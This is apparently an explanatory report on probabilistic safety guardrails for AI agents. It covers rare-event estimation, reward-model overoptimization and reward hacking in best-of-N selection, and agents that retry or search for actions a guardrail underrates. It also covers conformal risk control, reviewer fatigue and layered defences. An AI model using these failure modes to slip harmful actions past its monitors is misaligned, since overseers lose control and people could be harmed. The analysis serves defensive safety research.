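If an estimate of the failure rate changes smoothly with a network's parameters, developers can train the network to lower the estimate. Wu and Hilton point out that doing this with importance sampling is essentially *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Activation extrapolation could go further because it doesn't need an example of a failure. The Alignment Research Center describes a version in which developers look for the bell-curve distribution of inputs with the highest estimated risk, then train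 the network to lower that estimate.

But the model might learn to lower the estimate without becoming much safer. In the earlier bell-curve example, the gap between two scores averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so the estimated failure rate is 2.9 × 10^-7. Suppose this estimate is right for ordinary inputs, but one input in a million contains a password that always closes the gap. The true rate is then about 1.3 × 10^-6.

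Training might then halve the standard deviation for ordinary inputs and leave the response to the password unchanged. The estimate would fall by a factor of about 40 million billion, to about 8 × 10^-24, but the true rate would fall by only about 22%, to 10^-6. The password inputs are too rare to noticeably affect the fitted curve.

Wu and Hilton note that adversarial training against one search method generally gives only weak protection against others. A low failure rate on the method used in training is therefore poor evidence of safety, so developers should keep at least one estimation method out of training and use it only for the final check.

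The easiest way to lower a guardrail's miss rate is to block everything, so the training objective would also have to penalise false alarms. If the stronger check is closer than the predictor to the exact posterior, this training could reduce the gap between Q and P_n, at least on actions like those in the audit.

The Scientist AI's consequence-invariant training restricts this approach. Its rules forbid even choosing the predictor version with the lowest estimated accident rate, but developers could add an audit's findings to the data for a later training run.

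### When the beliefs are wrong

Suppose theory B is true at the chemical plant, so the proposed change has a 10% chance of causing an accident, and the threshold C is 0.01. The table shows what happens as developers remove the errors one at a time, starting with the network that gives theory B too little weight.

| Source of the estimate | Probability of harm | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|
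| 100 theories sampled by weight (usual result) | 0 | Allow |
| Perfect averaging over the network's theories (Q) | 0.00001 | Allow |
| Network retrained to match the exact posterior (P_n) | 0.001 | Allow |
| Real-world probability (P*) | 0.1 | Block |

Perfect sampling and training raise the estimate from zero to 0.001, but the guardrail still allows the change. If an audit's stronger check calculated the exact posterior from the same records, it would also put the risk below C, so the audit would find nothing wrong.

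New evidence can change the decision. In the earlier inspection example, an inspection is five times as likely to find a fault if theory B is true. If two such inspections both find faults, theory B's weight rises from 1% to about 20%. The posterior probability of harm is then about 0.02, so the guardrail blocks the change.

### The cost of each decision

An audit can use far more computation than a check that runs before every action. Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 65,000 model calls per estimate, which would take about 66 seconds at a thousand calls a second. That is short enough for an audit, but most agents would be unusable if they had to wait that long before each action. An agent that takes a million actions a day would also need about 65 billion calls a day. Evaluating 100 sampled theories before each action would take the same agent a tenth of a second per action and 100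 million calls a day.

If the stronger check costs $50 per action, checking 1,000 actions in an audit costs $50,000, while checking all the agent's actions would cost $50 million a day. But developers have to repeat the audit when they change the guardrail or the agent, or when the agent starts doing different work. The Alignment Research Center adds that checking every output could itself be catastrophic in an emergency if there is no safe fallback when the check blocks something.

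### Existing systems

No published system seems to combine one of these rare-event estimators with a guardrail that blocks actions based on their probability of harm. The Scientist AI is designed to average over sampled explanations, but the safety case describes ordinary Monte Carlo sampling.

*ProbGuard* (2026), one of the closest systems, trains a guardrail to predict the probability that a language model's unfinished answer will become unsafe. The training targets come from sampling continuations of the answer. If developers sampled 100 continuations, for example, the smallest nonzero target would be 1%. The prediction is also about what the model will write, not whether someone will be harmed. An earlier system with the same name, *ProbGuard* (2025), models an agent's behaviour and intervenes when the agent becomes too likely to break a safety rule.

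*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to estimate immediate and later risks. It can allow an action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving a world model's predictions more influence over an agent's decisions didn't consistently improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments. Using the predictions to constrain the agent could reduce the number of tasks it completed, and made each run substantially more expensive.

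## What happens when an agent searches for actions that the guardrail underrates?

Suppose a guardrail wrongly allows one harmful action in a thousand. If an agent proposes a single harmful action, the guardrail will almost certainly block it. But if the agent responds to each block by trying something else, and the guardrail's errors on the alternatives are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 harmful candidates gets through is

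1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

With ten candidates, the agent has about a 1% chance of finding an action that the guardrail underrates, and with 10,000 the chance is nearly 100%. The guardrail is equally accurate in each case. The search is less productive when the guardrail's errors share a cause. If the guardrail recognises that a command disables the safety valve, rewording the command a thousand times may achieve little, so the agent gains most from candidates that differ in substance.

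### The lowest of many estimates

Selection also distorts the estimates themselves. Suppose N actions all have the same real-world probability of harm, and the errors in the guardrail's estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on zero. Overestimates and underestimates then balance across all the actions, but the lowest estimate is nearly always too low. On average it falls below the truth by

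σ × m_N,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the same formula for the highest bid in an auction. The table shows the result for two sizes of error.

| Candidates (N) | m_N | Underestimate if σ is a factor of 3 | Underestimate if σ is a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
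| 10 | 1.54 | 5 times | 35 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 35 times | 1,700 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 210 times | 73,000 times |

If each action has a true risk of 10^-5, the threshold C is 10^-8 and σ is a factor of 10, then the guardrail allows a randomly chosen action about 0.13% of the time. Among 1,000 such actions, it has a 74% chance of allowing at least one.

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006). Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

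When the candidates differ in real risk, a low estimate partly reflects low real risk. Suppose real risks and estimation errors each have a standard deviation of a factor of 10. The action with the lowest of 1,000 estimates will typically be about 200 times safer than the average candidate, but about 200 times riskier than its estimate. An agent that simply looked for the lowest estimate would therefore tend to find safer actions.

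Most agents instead look for whatever best completes the task, and need only a risk estimate below C. If the most rewarding actions are also dangerous, as in the exploding bandit, any that get through are ones whose risk the guardrail has underestimated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes a calculation showing that this happens even with one candidate. Applied to a guardrail, the calculation implies that if an action's true risk is one standard deviation above the threshold, the guardrail will allow it 16% of the time, and its estimate in those cases will be about 1.5 standard deviations too low on average.

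### Why calibration on ordinary actions says little

Suppose there are a million possible setting changes at the chemical plant, and the guardrail gives each a risk of 10^-9. All but one are harmless, and the exception has a risk of 0.001. The guardrail is calibrated for changes chosen at random, because the average risk is exactly 10^-9. But if the dangerous change also speeds up production, an agent trying to increase output may find it and use it every day. The risk of that change is a million times the estimate, and the plant can expect an accident in about three years.

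*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that a model can be accurate, stable and well calibrated and still greatly overrate the option that an optimiser picks. In its example, adapted here to the plant, output rises steadily until a control reaches 99% of its range, then drops to zero at 100%. A straight line fits these data very well, with an average squared error of about 0.003 if peak output is 1. But the line is highest at 100%, where it predicts 0.995 and the real output is zero. A straight line can't follow the drop, so neither more data nor a second line fitted to separate data would correct the mistake.

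Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance, yet a standard method gave an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Published estimates for real programmes, made with similar methods, range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method could produce such estimates even if there were no gains, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false.

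An exact posterior, P_n, would avoid much of this problem. It already accounts for all the data, so choosing an action using the same data doesn't bias its estimate. The harm bound with a plausibility cut-off also covers every possible action at once, so a longer search doesn't weaken it. But a search can find the actions where the trained predictor, Q, approximates P_n worst. These are the loopholes that Bengio and colleagues leave as an open problem. An agent may also know something that the guardrail doesn't, such as the result of its own test of the valve, and choose accordingly.

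### Experiments with reward models

Researchers have measured the effects of selection on *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller ones on its preferences. As N grew, the true score of the chosen answer, according to the large model, first rose and then fell. The gain over an ordinary answer followed the formula

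gain = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of ln N − (N − 1)/N, a measure of how far the selected answers diverge from ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. If the true score peaks at N = 100, the formula implies that the entire gain disappears at about five million.

With independent bell-curve errors, the true score would rise more slowly than the estimated score, but it would keep rising instead of falling as it did here. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors had some other distribution or that another mechanism was involved. The underestimates in the table above may therefore be too small for a real guardrail.

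The errors don't have to be widespread for a search to exploit them. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) made a reward model wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. They compared best-of-N, which picks the answer the reward model scores highest out of N, with a selection rule tuned to avoid reward hacking. When N was about 50 or more, the tuned rule's true score was about 10% higher.

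More recent experiments show how large the fall can be. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a three-billion-parameter language model. The last column shows the effect of penalizing unfamiliar answers.

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
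| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

More training data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The largest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

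All these experiments measured the quality of answers, so their figures don't carry over to estimates of harm. But they show that selection can exploit errors without intent to deceive. In best-of-N sampling, the model that writes the answers never sees the scores, and a simple rule picks the answer with the highest score. Developers could cause the same problem by training 100 versions of an agent and deploying the one that completes the most tasks with the guardrail on. That version may rely on methods whose risk the guardrail underrates.

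Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed and imperfect measure of good outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. Deliberate attacks on learned classifiers are a harder case of the same problem, because the attacker searches specifically for the classifier's mistakes.

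### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to allow fewer attempts. If the guardrail misses 0.1% of harmful actions, a limit of ten candidates per task keeps the chance of at least one miss per task to about 1%. But if an agent uses all ten attempts on harmful candidates in each of 100 tasks, the guardrail again has to screen 1,000 candidates, and the chance returns to 63%. A limit on attempts also doesn't account for selection that took place during training.

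Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as N grows in best-of-N sampling, the true score keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction only once. Developers can therefore search for the best N, but only if they have the true scores of some sample answers. For catastrophes, they would need reliable measurements of the same risks that are hard for the guardrail to estimate.

A bound from Aouad and colleagues suggests limiting how far the agent's choices diverge from some baseline. If errors on the baseline's actions follow a bell curve, selection can make the average estimate too low by at most

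σ × √(2K),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a K of about 5.9, so the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.24 in the table. The bound also covers agents shaped by training, but it depends on the errors having thin tails. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

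### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It moves extreme estimates towards the typical value, and moves them further when the estimates are noisier. Suppose C is 10^-8, the typical candidate has a risk of 10^-5, and real risks and errors both have a standard deviation of a factor of 10. The lowest of 1,000 estimates will be around 3 × 10^-10. The correction moves it halfway to the typical risk on a logarithmic scale, to about 5 × 10^-8, which is above C, so the guardrail blocks the action.

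This correction requires knowing the spread of the real risks and the spread of the errors, but not the number of candidates. Developers have little evidence about either spread at such small probabilities. Bastani and colleagues add that common corrections assume the original estimates are unbiased, so those corrections would fail in the straight-line example.

Hu and Tang tested corrections in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept changes that scored better on a small set of questions. In one check with 16 questions, the winning changes looked 5.0 percentage points better on average than they were, and a correction reduced this overestimate to 0.6 points. But acceptance rules designed to allow for noise didn't improve the final results of complete runs. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly notes that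 corrections applied after a choice don't improve the choice. This limitation matters less for a guardrail, because an accurate estimate is enough to block the action.

Yu and colleagues corrected the reward model in another way. They trained a second network to predict its internal values on typical answers, and lowered an answer's score when the prediction was poor. They trained this network only on GSM8K, but the penalty also helped on the other two tests. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error worked even better, with 22.1% accuracy at N = 512.

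A guardrail could similarly raise its estimates for unfamiliar actions. That would catch some loopholes but miss a routine-looking command that disables the valve. It would also block many useful new actions.

### Combining estimators

Averaging several estimators reduces the errors that they don't share. Arbuzov calculates that k judges whose biases have a correlation of ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

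independent judges. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore worth only about 1.1.

Suppose a guardrail averages the logarithms of 12 estimates, whose errors each have a standard deviation of a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the lowest of 1,000 averages is typically about nine times too low, compared with 1,700 times for a single estimator. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the lowest average is about 1,200 times too low. Language models trained on similar data may well have highly correlated errors.

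A guardrail can also require every estimator to approve an action. If two estimators each miss 0.1% of harmful actions independently, both miss the same action only one time in a million, and a search through 1,000 harmful candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding one that both miss. If the second estimator misses half of the actions that the first misses, the chance is 39%. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, including one that found, according to its title, that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

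### Hiding the score

An agent that can't see the guardrail's estimates can't compare them or make small changes to lower them. An agent built on a similar language model may be able to predict them, however, and the agent in the example at the start of this section only needs to know whether an action was allowed or blocked. An agent that keeps trying until something passes selects for actions that the guardrail underrates, and training that rewards completed tasks does the same over a longer period. Hiding the estimates is therefore more useful if a block ends the attempt or sends it to a person.

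### Testing the actions that the agent selects

Developers can also audit the actions that get past the guardrail when the agent searches as hard as it will in deployment. If they checked 3,000 independent actions of this kind and found no misses, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is near 10^-8 would be as impractical as it is for ordinary actions.

The test cases must not be used for selection. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, loops that selected instructions using 16 questions finished with scores 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on new questions. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Developers who use an audit to repair a guardrail therefore need new cases to test the repair.

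Auditing the guardrail with a stronger check can't reveal errors that both share. Bastani and colleagues recommend using real outcomes from randomly assigned decisions instead of a model's predictions, but nobody can safely collect such data on catastrophes.

The results also apply only to the amount of search tested. Suppose σ is a factor of 10 and developers test an agent that considers ten candidates. They find that the selected estimates are typically 35 times too low, so they multiply all estimates by 35. If a later agent considers 1,000 candidates, its selected estimates will still be about 50 times too low.

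## How should a threshold be set when the estimate cannot be trusted?

Corrections for selection assume that developers know roughly how large a guardrail's errors are. But an estimate can rest on a mistake nobody has noticed, such as a missing theory or a bug in the code. At very small probabilities, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the estimate.

### The floor under a small estimate

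A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. The full probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(sound) × estimate + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed).

Suppose a guardrail's estimate for an action is 10^-9, there is a 0.1% chance that the estimate rests on a mistake, and the action has a 1% chance of causing harm if it does. Then

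0.999 × 10^-9 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 10^-5.

The result is 10,000 times the estimate, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If a better network output 10^-12, the result would barely change. With a threshold of 10^-8, the guardrail should block the action unless the chance of a mistake is below about one in a million.

A 0.1% chance of a mistake may even be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. They also examine a safety argument that put the risk of a New York particle collider destroying the Earth below 2 × 10^-9 per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that it is flawed. It was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety although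 nobody could have observed the alternative. The flaw went unnoticed for the collider's first five years. The corrected analysis still put the risk below 10^-12 per year, so this example of an expert argument failing doesn't show that disaster is likely when such arguments fail.

Physicists have stated even smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist gave a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure.

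### Objections to the floor

The result depends heavily on the last number, the probability of harm if the estimate is flawed, which is itself a guess. In the example, changing it from one in a million to one in ten moves the result from 2 × 10^-9 to 10^-4. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to use, and instead calculate how low it must be for the action to be acceptable. With a threshold of 10^-8 and a 0.1% chance that the estimate is flawed, the probability of harm given a flaw must be below about 10^-5. Someone who wants to allow the action then has to argue that the probability is that low.

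An agent that can only read a public web page has few ways to damage a chemical plant, however wrong the guardrail is. The floor should therefore depend on the worst an action could do, which developers can often judge more easily than a probability of 10^-9.

Experience also lowers the floor, but only for actions that have been tried. If a mistake would give each action a 1% chance of causing harm, 1,000 safe repetitions reduce the chance that such a mistake exists from 0.1% to about 4 × 10^-8. Mistakes that cause harm less often are harder to rule out. After the same 1,000 repetitions, the possibility of a mistake that causes harm once in a thousand times would still add about 4 × 10^-7 to the risk. It takes about 37,000 safe repetitions to bring the added risk below 10^-8 whatever the mistake's rate of harm. The 3/n rule requires 300 million, far more than this calculation, which starts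 from 99.9% confidence in the estimate.

An estimate of 10^-9 can be too low by almost 1 but too high by at most 10^-9, so errors in the two directions need not cancel out, even if they are equally likely. Some small probabilities are still meaningful despite the floor. Ord and colleagues note that people who run lotteries correctly predict probabilities below one in a million because they understand the mechanism.

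The argument for correcting the estimate could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues give an example in which both unknown numbers are 0.1%, which raises an estimate of 10^-9 to 10^-6. If there is a 90% chance that this correction is misguided and the original estimate should stand, the weighted average is still about 10^-7, a hundred times the original estimate.

A second, independent argument lowers the floor. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the floor in the first example falls from 10^-5 to 10^-8. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this structure. Its first argument was that any black holes would decay. Its second was that if they didn't decay, they would be unable to lose their electric charge. Its third was that if they could lose it, the survival of dense stars would rule out any that grew fast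 enough to matter.

### Margins, ensembles and confidence bounds

Developers can choose among several rules for acting on an unreliable estimate. The table shows what each would require or achieve with a threshold C of 10^-8.

| Rule | Main assumption | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Divide C by a safety factor | The spread of the errors is known | Allow only estimates below 4.7 × 10^-11 |
| Use the highest of five estimates | The errors are independent | All five are too low 3% of the time |
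| Use an upper confidence bound | Past trials are independent and comparable | 300 million trials without harm |
| Conformal risk control | Past and future actions are exchangeable | About 100 million actions with known outcomes |
| Sort actions into risk classes | The sorting is correct | Risks within a class differ by up to ten times |
| Review between two thresholds | Reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions | Review estimates from 5.6 × 10^-10 to 9.5 × 10^-8 |

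The first row assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 10. Dividing C by 214 then leaves a 1% chance that an action with a true risk of C passes. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires a factor of about 56,000. A safety factor suits errors proportional to the true risk, but it doesn't deal with the floor. If the guardrail has never learned about a danger and outputs 10^-12, the action passes even with a factor of 1,000.

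*Ensembles* can catch some of these omissions. Developers train several networks and use the highest estimate, much as the cautious bound from Bengio and colleagues uses the most alarming plausible theory. If each of five estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, all five are too low about 3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, that rises to about 35%. If all five networks were trained on records that contain no evidence of theory B, the highest estimate may be as wrong as any other. When the errors are independent and have the same spread as before, the method also overestimates the risk, typically by a factor of about 15.

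An upper confidence bound depends only on the number of trials and accidents, so a flaw in the network can't affect it. But it is no lower for an obviously safe action than for a dangerous one with the same record. After a million harmless trials, the 95% bound is 3 × 10^-6, whether the action is opening a text file or changing a reactor setting.

A 95% bound is also too low up to one time in 20. A developer who computes a separate bound for each of 1,000 kinds of action should expect up to 50 of them to be too low. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the developer must use a bound of about 9.9/n instead of 3/n, which requires 990 million harmless trials for each kind of action.

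### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* uses the network's scores without trusting them as probabilities. Developers collect n past actions, score each one, and find out which were harmful. They then choose the highest cut-off on the score that satisfies

(harmful actions below the cut-off + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ risk budget.

With 999 past actions and a budget of 1%, the cut-off can let through at most nine harmful ones.

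The proof in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the past actions and the next one would be equally probable in any order. The next action is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is the average over all of them. Its outcome is still unknown, so the formula adds 1 to cover the worst case. The loss must also be bounded and change in only one direction as the cut-off moves. Even if the network's scores are useless, the method meets its budget by blocking almost everything.

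*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate phones. Its formula limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. The paper describes a budget of 1% as ensuring that, on average, at most 1% of the actions the agent carries out are harmful, but if the guardrail blocks half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the rest could be harmful.

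The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee also holds only on average, over possible sets of past actions and over the next action. A developer has only one set of past actions, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that exceeds the budget throughout deployment.

For catastrophes, sample size is the main obstacle. Even if no harmful action passes, the left side of the formula can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so a budget of 10^-8 requires 99,999,999 past actions. With fewer, only blocking every action meets the budget. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) tries to overcome this limit, in the related problem of predicting a range for a quantity, by fitting a curve to the most extreme scores. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the guarantee for a method of this kind as asymptotic and dependent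 on certain assumptions. Such a method therefore loses the original's main attraction, a guarantee that holds for a finite sample with any distribution.

Agents also break exchangeability. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that when developers update an agent using its past results, the new agent generates different data, so the standard guarantees don't directly apply. An agent that keeps searching until something passes the guardrail causes a similar problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It limits how much more likely the agent can be to take any action than an existing safe policy would be, and uses the safe policy's data to set that limit. This handles changes in the agent's behaviour, but developers may have to recalibrate if the world changes too. They also need a starting policy whose risk they already accept.

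The unit in which harm is measured also matters. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note, and later emails the note to an outsider. If the episode has 20 steps and only the email counts as harmful, the harm rate per step is 5%, but the leak is complete. In tests with two 14-billion-parameter models, the paper compared a guardrail calibrated on harm per step with guardrails calibrated on harm per episode. At three of the four settings shown, the per-step guardrail allowed as much harm per episode as having no guardrail. The per-episode guardrails kept average harm within the budget, but at strict budgets they stopped almost every episode. Each calibration used 492 episodes, so the budget could not be set below about 0.2%.

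### Risk classes and human review

Engineers often sort hazards into broad classes instead of comparing exact numbers. A table from IGEM, the British gas engineers' body, sets target frequencies for environmental accidents, falling tenfold with each class from 10^-1 for trivial incidents costing under £5,000 to 10^-7 for catastrophes costing over £500 million. In every class except the last, the highest cost multiplied by the target frequency is £500, so the table is a coarse version of the rule C = B/L.

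A developer could sort actions into risk classes by what they can affect, and require extra checks for any that can affect a safety system. The developer then wouldn't have to justify an estimate of 2 × 10^-9 over one of 3 × 10^-9. But a misclassified action gets the wrong limit, and assigning every action the highest risk in its class can overstate the risk tenfold.

When the estimate is doubtful, developers can send an action to a human reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it automatically. Suppose the earlier action is worth $100 and could cause a $10 billion loss, but the $5 review catches only 90% of harmful actions and approves all safe ones. Review is better than allowing the action if the risk is above 5.6 × 10^-10, because it then prevents more than $5 of expected loss. Blocking is better than review if the risk is above 9.5 × 10^-8, because the 10% of expected loss that review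 misses then exceeds the $95 left after paying for the review. The guardrail should send actions whose risk falls between those limits to a person.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a lower limit for the threshold by assuming a perfect reviewer and dividing the cost of a review by the cost of an error. An agent with biased probabilities asks for review at the wrong times. If its estimates were ten times too low, the guardrail in the example would allow actions with true risks of up to 5.6 × 10^-9 without review. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on sorting computer-security alerts, therefore also escalates uncertain cases that fall slightly below the threshold. A guardrail could do this by sending actions for review when the models in an ensemble disagree about them.

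Reviewers can't recognise a probability of 10^-8 either, but they can answer a more concrete question, such as whether a setting is connected to the safety valve.

### The cost of caution

All these rules block or delay useful actions. CORA wrongly interrupted only 0.42% of the time on ordinary phone tasks, but its false-alarm rate on a separate public benchmark was 54%. Applying the floor of 10^-5 to every action with a threshold of 10^-8 would block everything.

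Reviewers' time also limits how many actions can be sent to people. If an agent takes a million actions a day and 1% need a five-minute review, the reviews take about 830 hours a day, or the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers.

Tired reviewers may also approve things without reading them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them ambiguous or deceptive.

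| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if people review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, reviewing everything was always worse than reviewing a selection. This follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so the result doesn't show how quickly real reviewers tire. The simulation also counts only misses, though real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

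Blocking an action can itself be dangerous. Suppose a cooling pump fails, and starting the backup has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident, while waiting has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A guardrail with a threshold of 10^-8 would block the start and make an accident a thousand times more likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis in such cases. At a minimum, the guardrail should estimate the risks of both the action and its fallback, and allow for error in both estimates.

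### Tiny chances of vast harm

The rule C = B/L sets no lower limit on C. If someone claims that an action worth $100 could cause $10^30 of harm, C falls to 10^-28, and no one can show that a risk is that small. A guardrail that lowered C for every such claim would block every action. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imagined unarmed mugger who makes an incredible promise with enormous stakes.

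Ord and colleagues discuss the risk that dropping a pencil ends the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the risks cancel. This argument works well for arbitrary stories. But with stakes of $10^30, a difference of 10^-25 between the two probabilities is worth $100,000, and nobody can show that they match that closely. The argument also doesn't apply when there is a mechanism, even a far-fetched one.

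Another proposal is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. But if a guardrail ignored risks below 10^-10, an agent that took a million actions a day could accumulate up to 10^-4 of risk each day without triggering it. Whether the guardrail ignores a risk also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. It would ignore a risk of 10^-9 if someone described it as 100 separate, equally likely ways for the same accident to happen. Limiting the total ignored risk, over all actions and all the ways an accident could happen, would avoid both problems, but the developer would have to estimate that total.

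A third option is to cap the loss, so that claimed disasters larger than the cap don't lower C any further. The drawback is that real differences above the cap no longer count. If the cap is a million deaths, a risk to a billion people gets no more protection than a risk to a million.

A guardrail with a fixed C and a harm event specified in advance already has such a cap. A more extravagant story about the same event can't lower the threshold. It can only affect the decision by raising the event's estimated probability, and a well-trained predictor should give the story little weight.

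*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the mugging objection isn't relevant to AI, because people claim probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. That is a reasonable answer to whether we should take AI risk seriously at all. It doesn't help a guardrail that judges one action at a time, because nearly every individual action carries only a tiny risk.

### Several barriers instead of one estimate

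Nuclear engineers avoid depending on a single extremely reliable system. According to *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a plant should have five levels of defence, as independent of each other as practicable. The levels range from preventing faults to limiting the effects of a radioactive release, and each should compensate if the one before it fails.

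The guide also limits how reliable an operator can claim any single system to be, however many backup parts it has. The lowest failure probability an operator can claim is typically between 10^-3 and 10^-5, unless there is exceptional justification for a lower one. Reaching 10^-8 therefore takes at least two different systems. For single components such as pressure vessels, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* advises operators to avoid relying on claims of extremely high structural integrity where possible, and notes that plausible failure frequencies often can't be calculated.

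By that standard, a guardrail shouldn't have to provide all eight orders of magnitude of risk reduction by itself. Suppose a shutdown system and a physical barrier each fail to stop one accident in 100. If their failures are independent, together they let through one accident in 10,000. A developer who wants a total risk of 10^-8 per action can then set the guardrail's C at 10^-4. Networks can learn probabilities of that size more easily, developers can test them with tens of thousands of trials instead of hundreds of millions, and the floor of 10^-5 no longer makes the guardrail block every action. The guardrail must estimate the risk as if the other barriers were absent, or the developer will count their protection twice.

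### Failures with a common cause

Like the power cut in the earlier plant example, a shared cause can defeat several barriers at once. A standard correction for this, the *beta model*, assumes that a fixed share of each system's failures have a cause that disables both systems. Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 times, and 5% of those failures have a common cause. The probability that both fail is about

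(0.95 × 10^-4)² + 0.05 × 10^-4 ≈ 5 × 10^-6,

which is 500 times the 10^-8 that multiplication gives. A third system exposed to the same cause would barely help, because the second term would stay the same. To keep that term below 10^-8, at most one failure in 10,000 could have a common cause.

ONR lists shared power supplies, locations, operating principles and human errors as typical causes. Its main example is the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which a single event disrupted all the safety systems. The remedies are to separate the systems physically and make them work in different ways. For example, a reactor can have both control rods and a supply of water containing boron, and different teams can maintain them.

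AI safeguards may share more weaknesses than pumps do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they could fail, and notes that combining techniques with identical weaknesses would give no more protection than using one. Two language models trained on similar text may both miss theory B, and so may a human reviewer who relies on the agent's description of an action. An agent that searches for actions that pass every check can also make the safeguards fail together by finding cases where their separate weaknesses overlap.

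The chemical plant's safety valve is a second barrier that works without predicting anything. But if theory B is true, the setting whose risk the guardrail underestimates also disables the valve, so a single mistake would remove both barriers. A valve that no software can change would still work.
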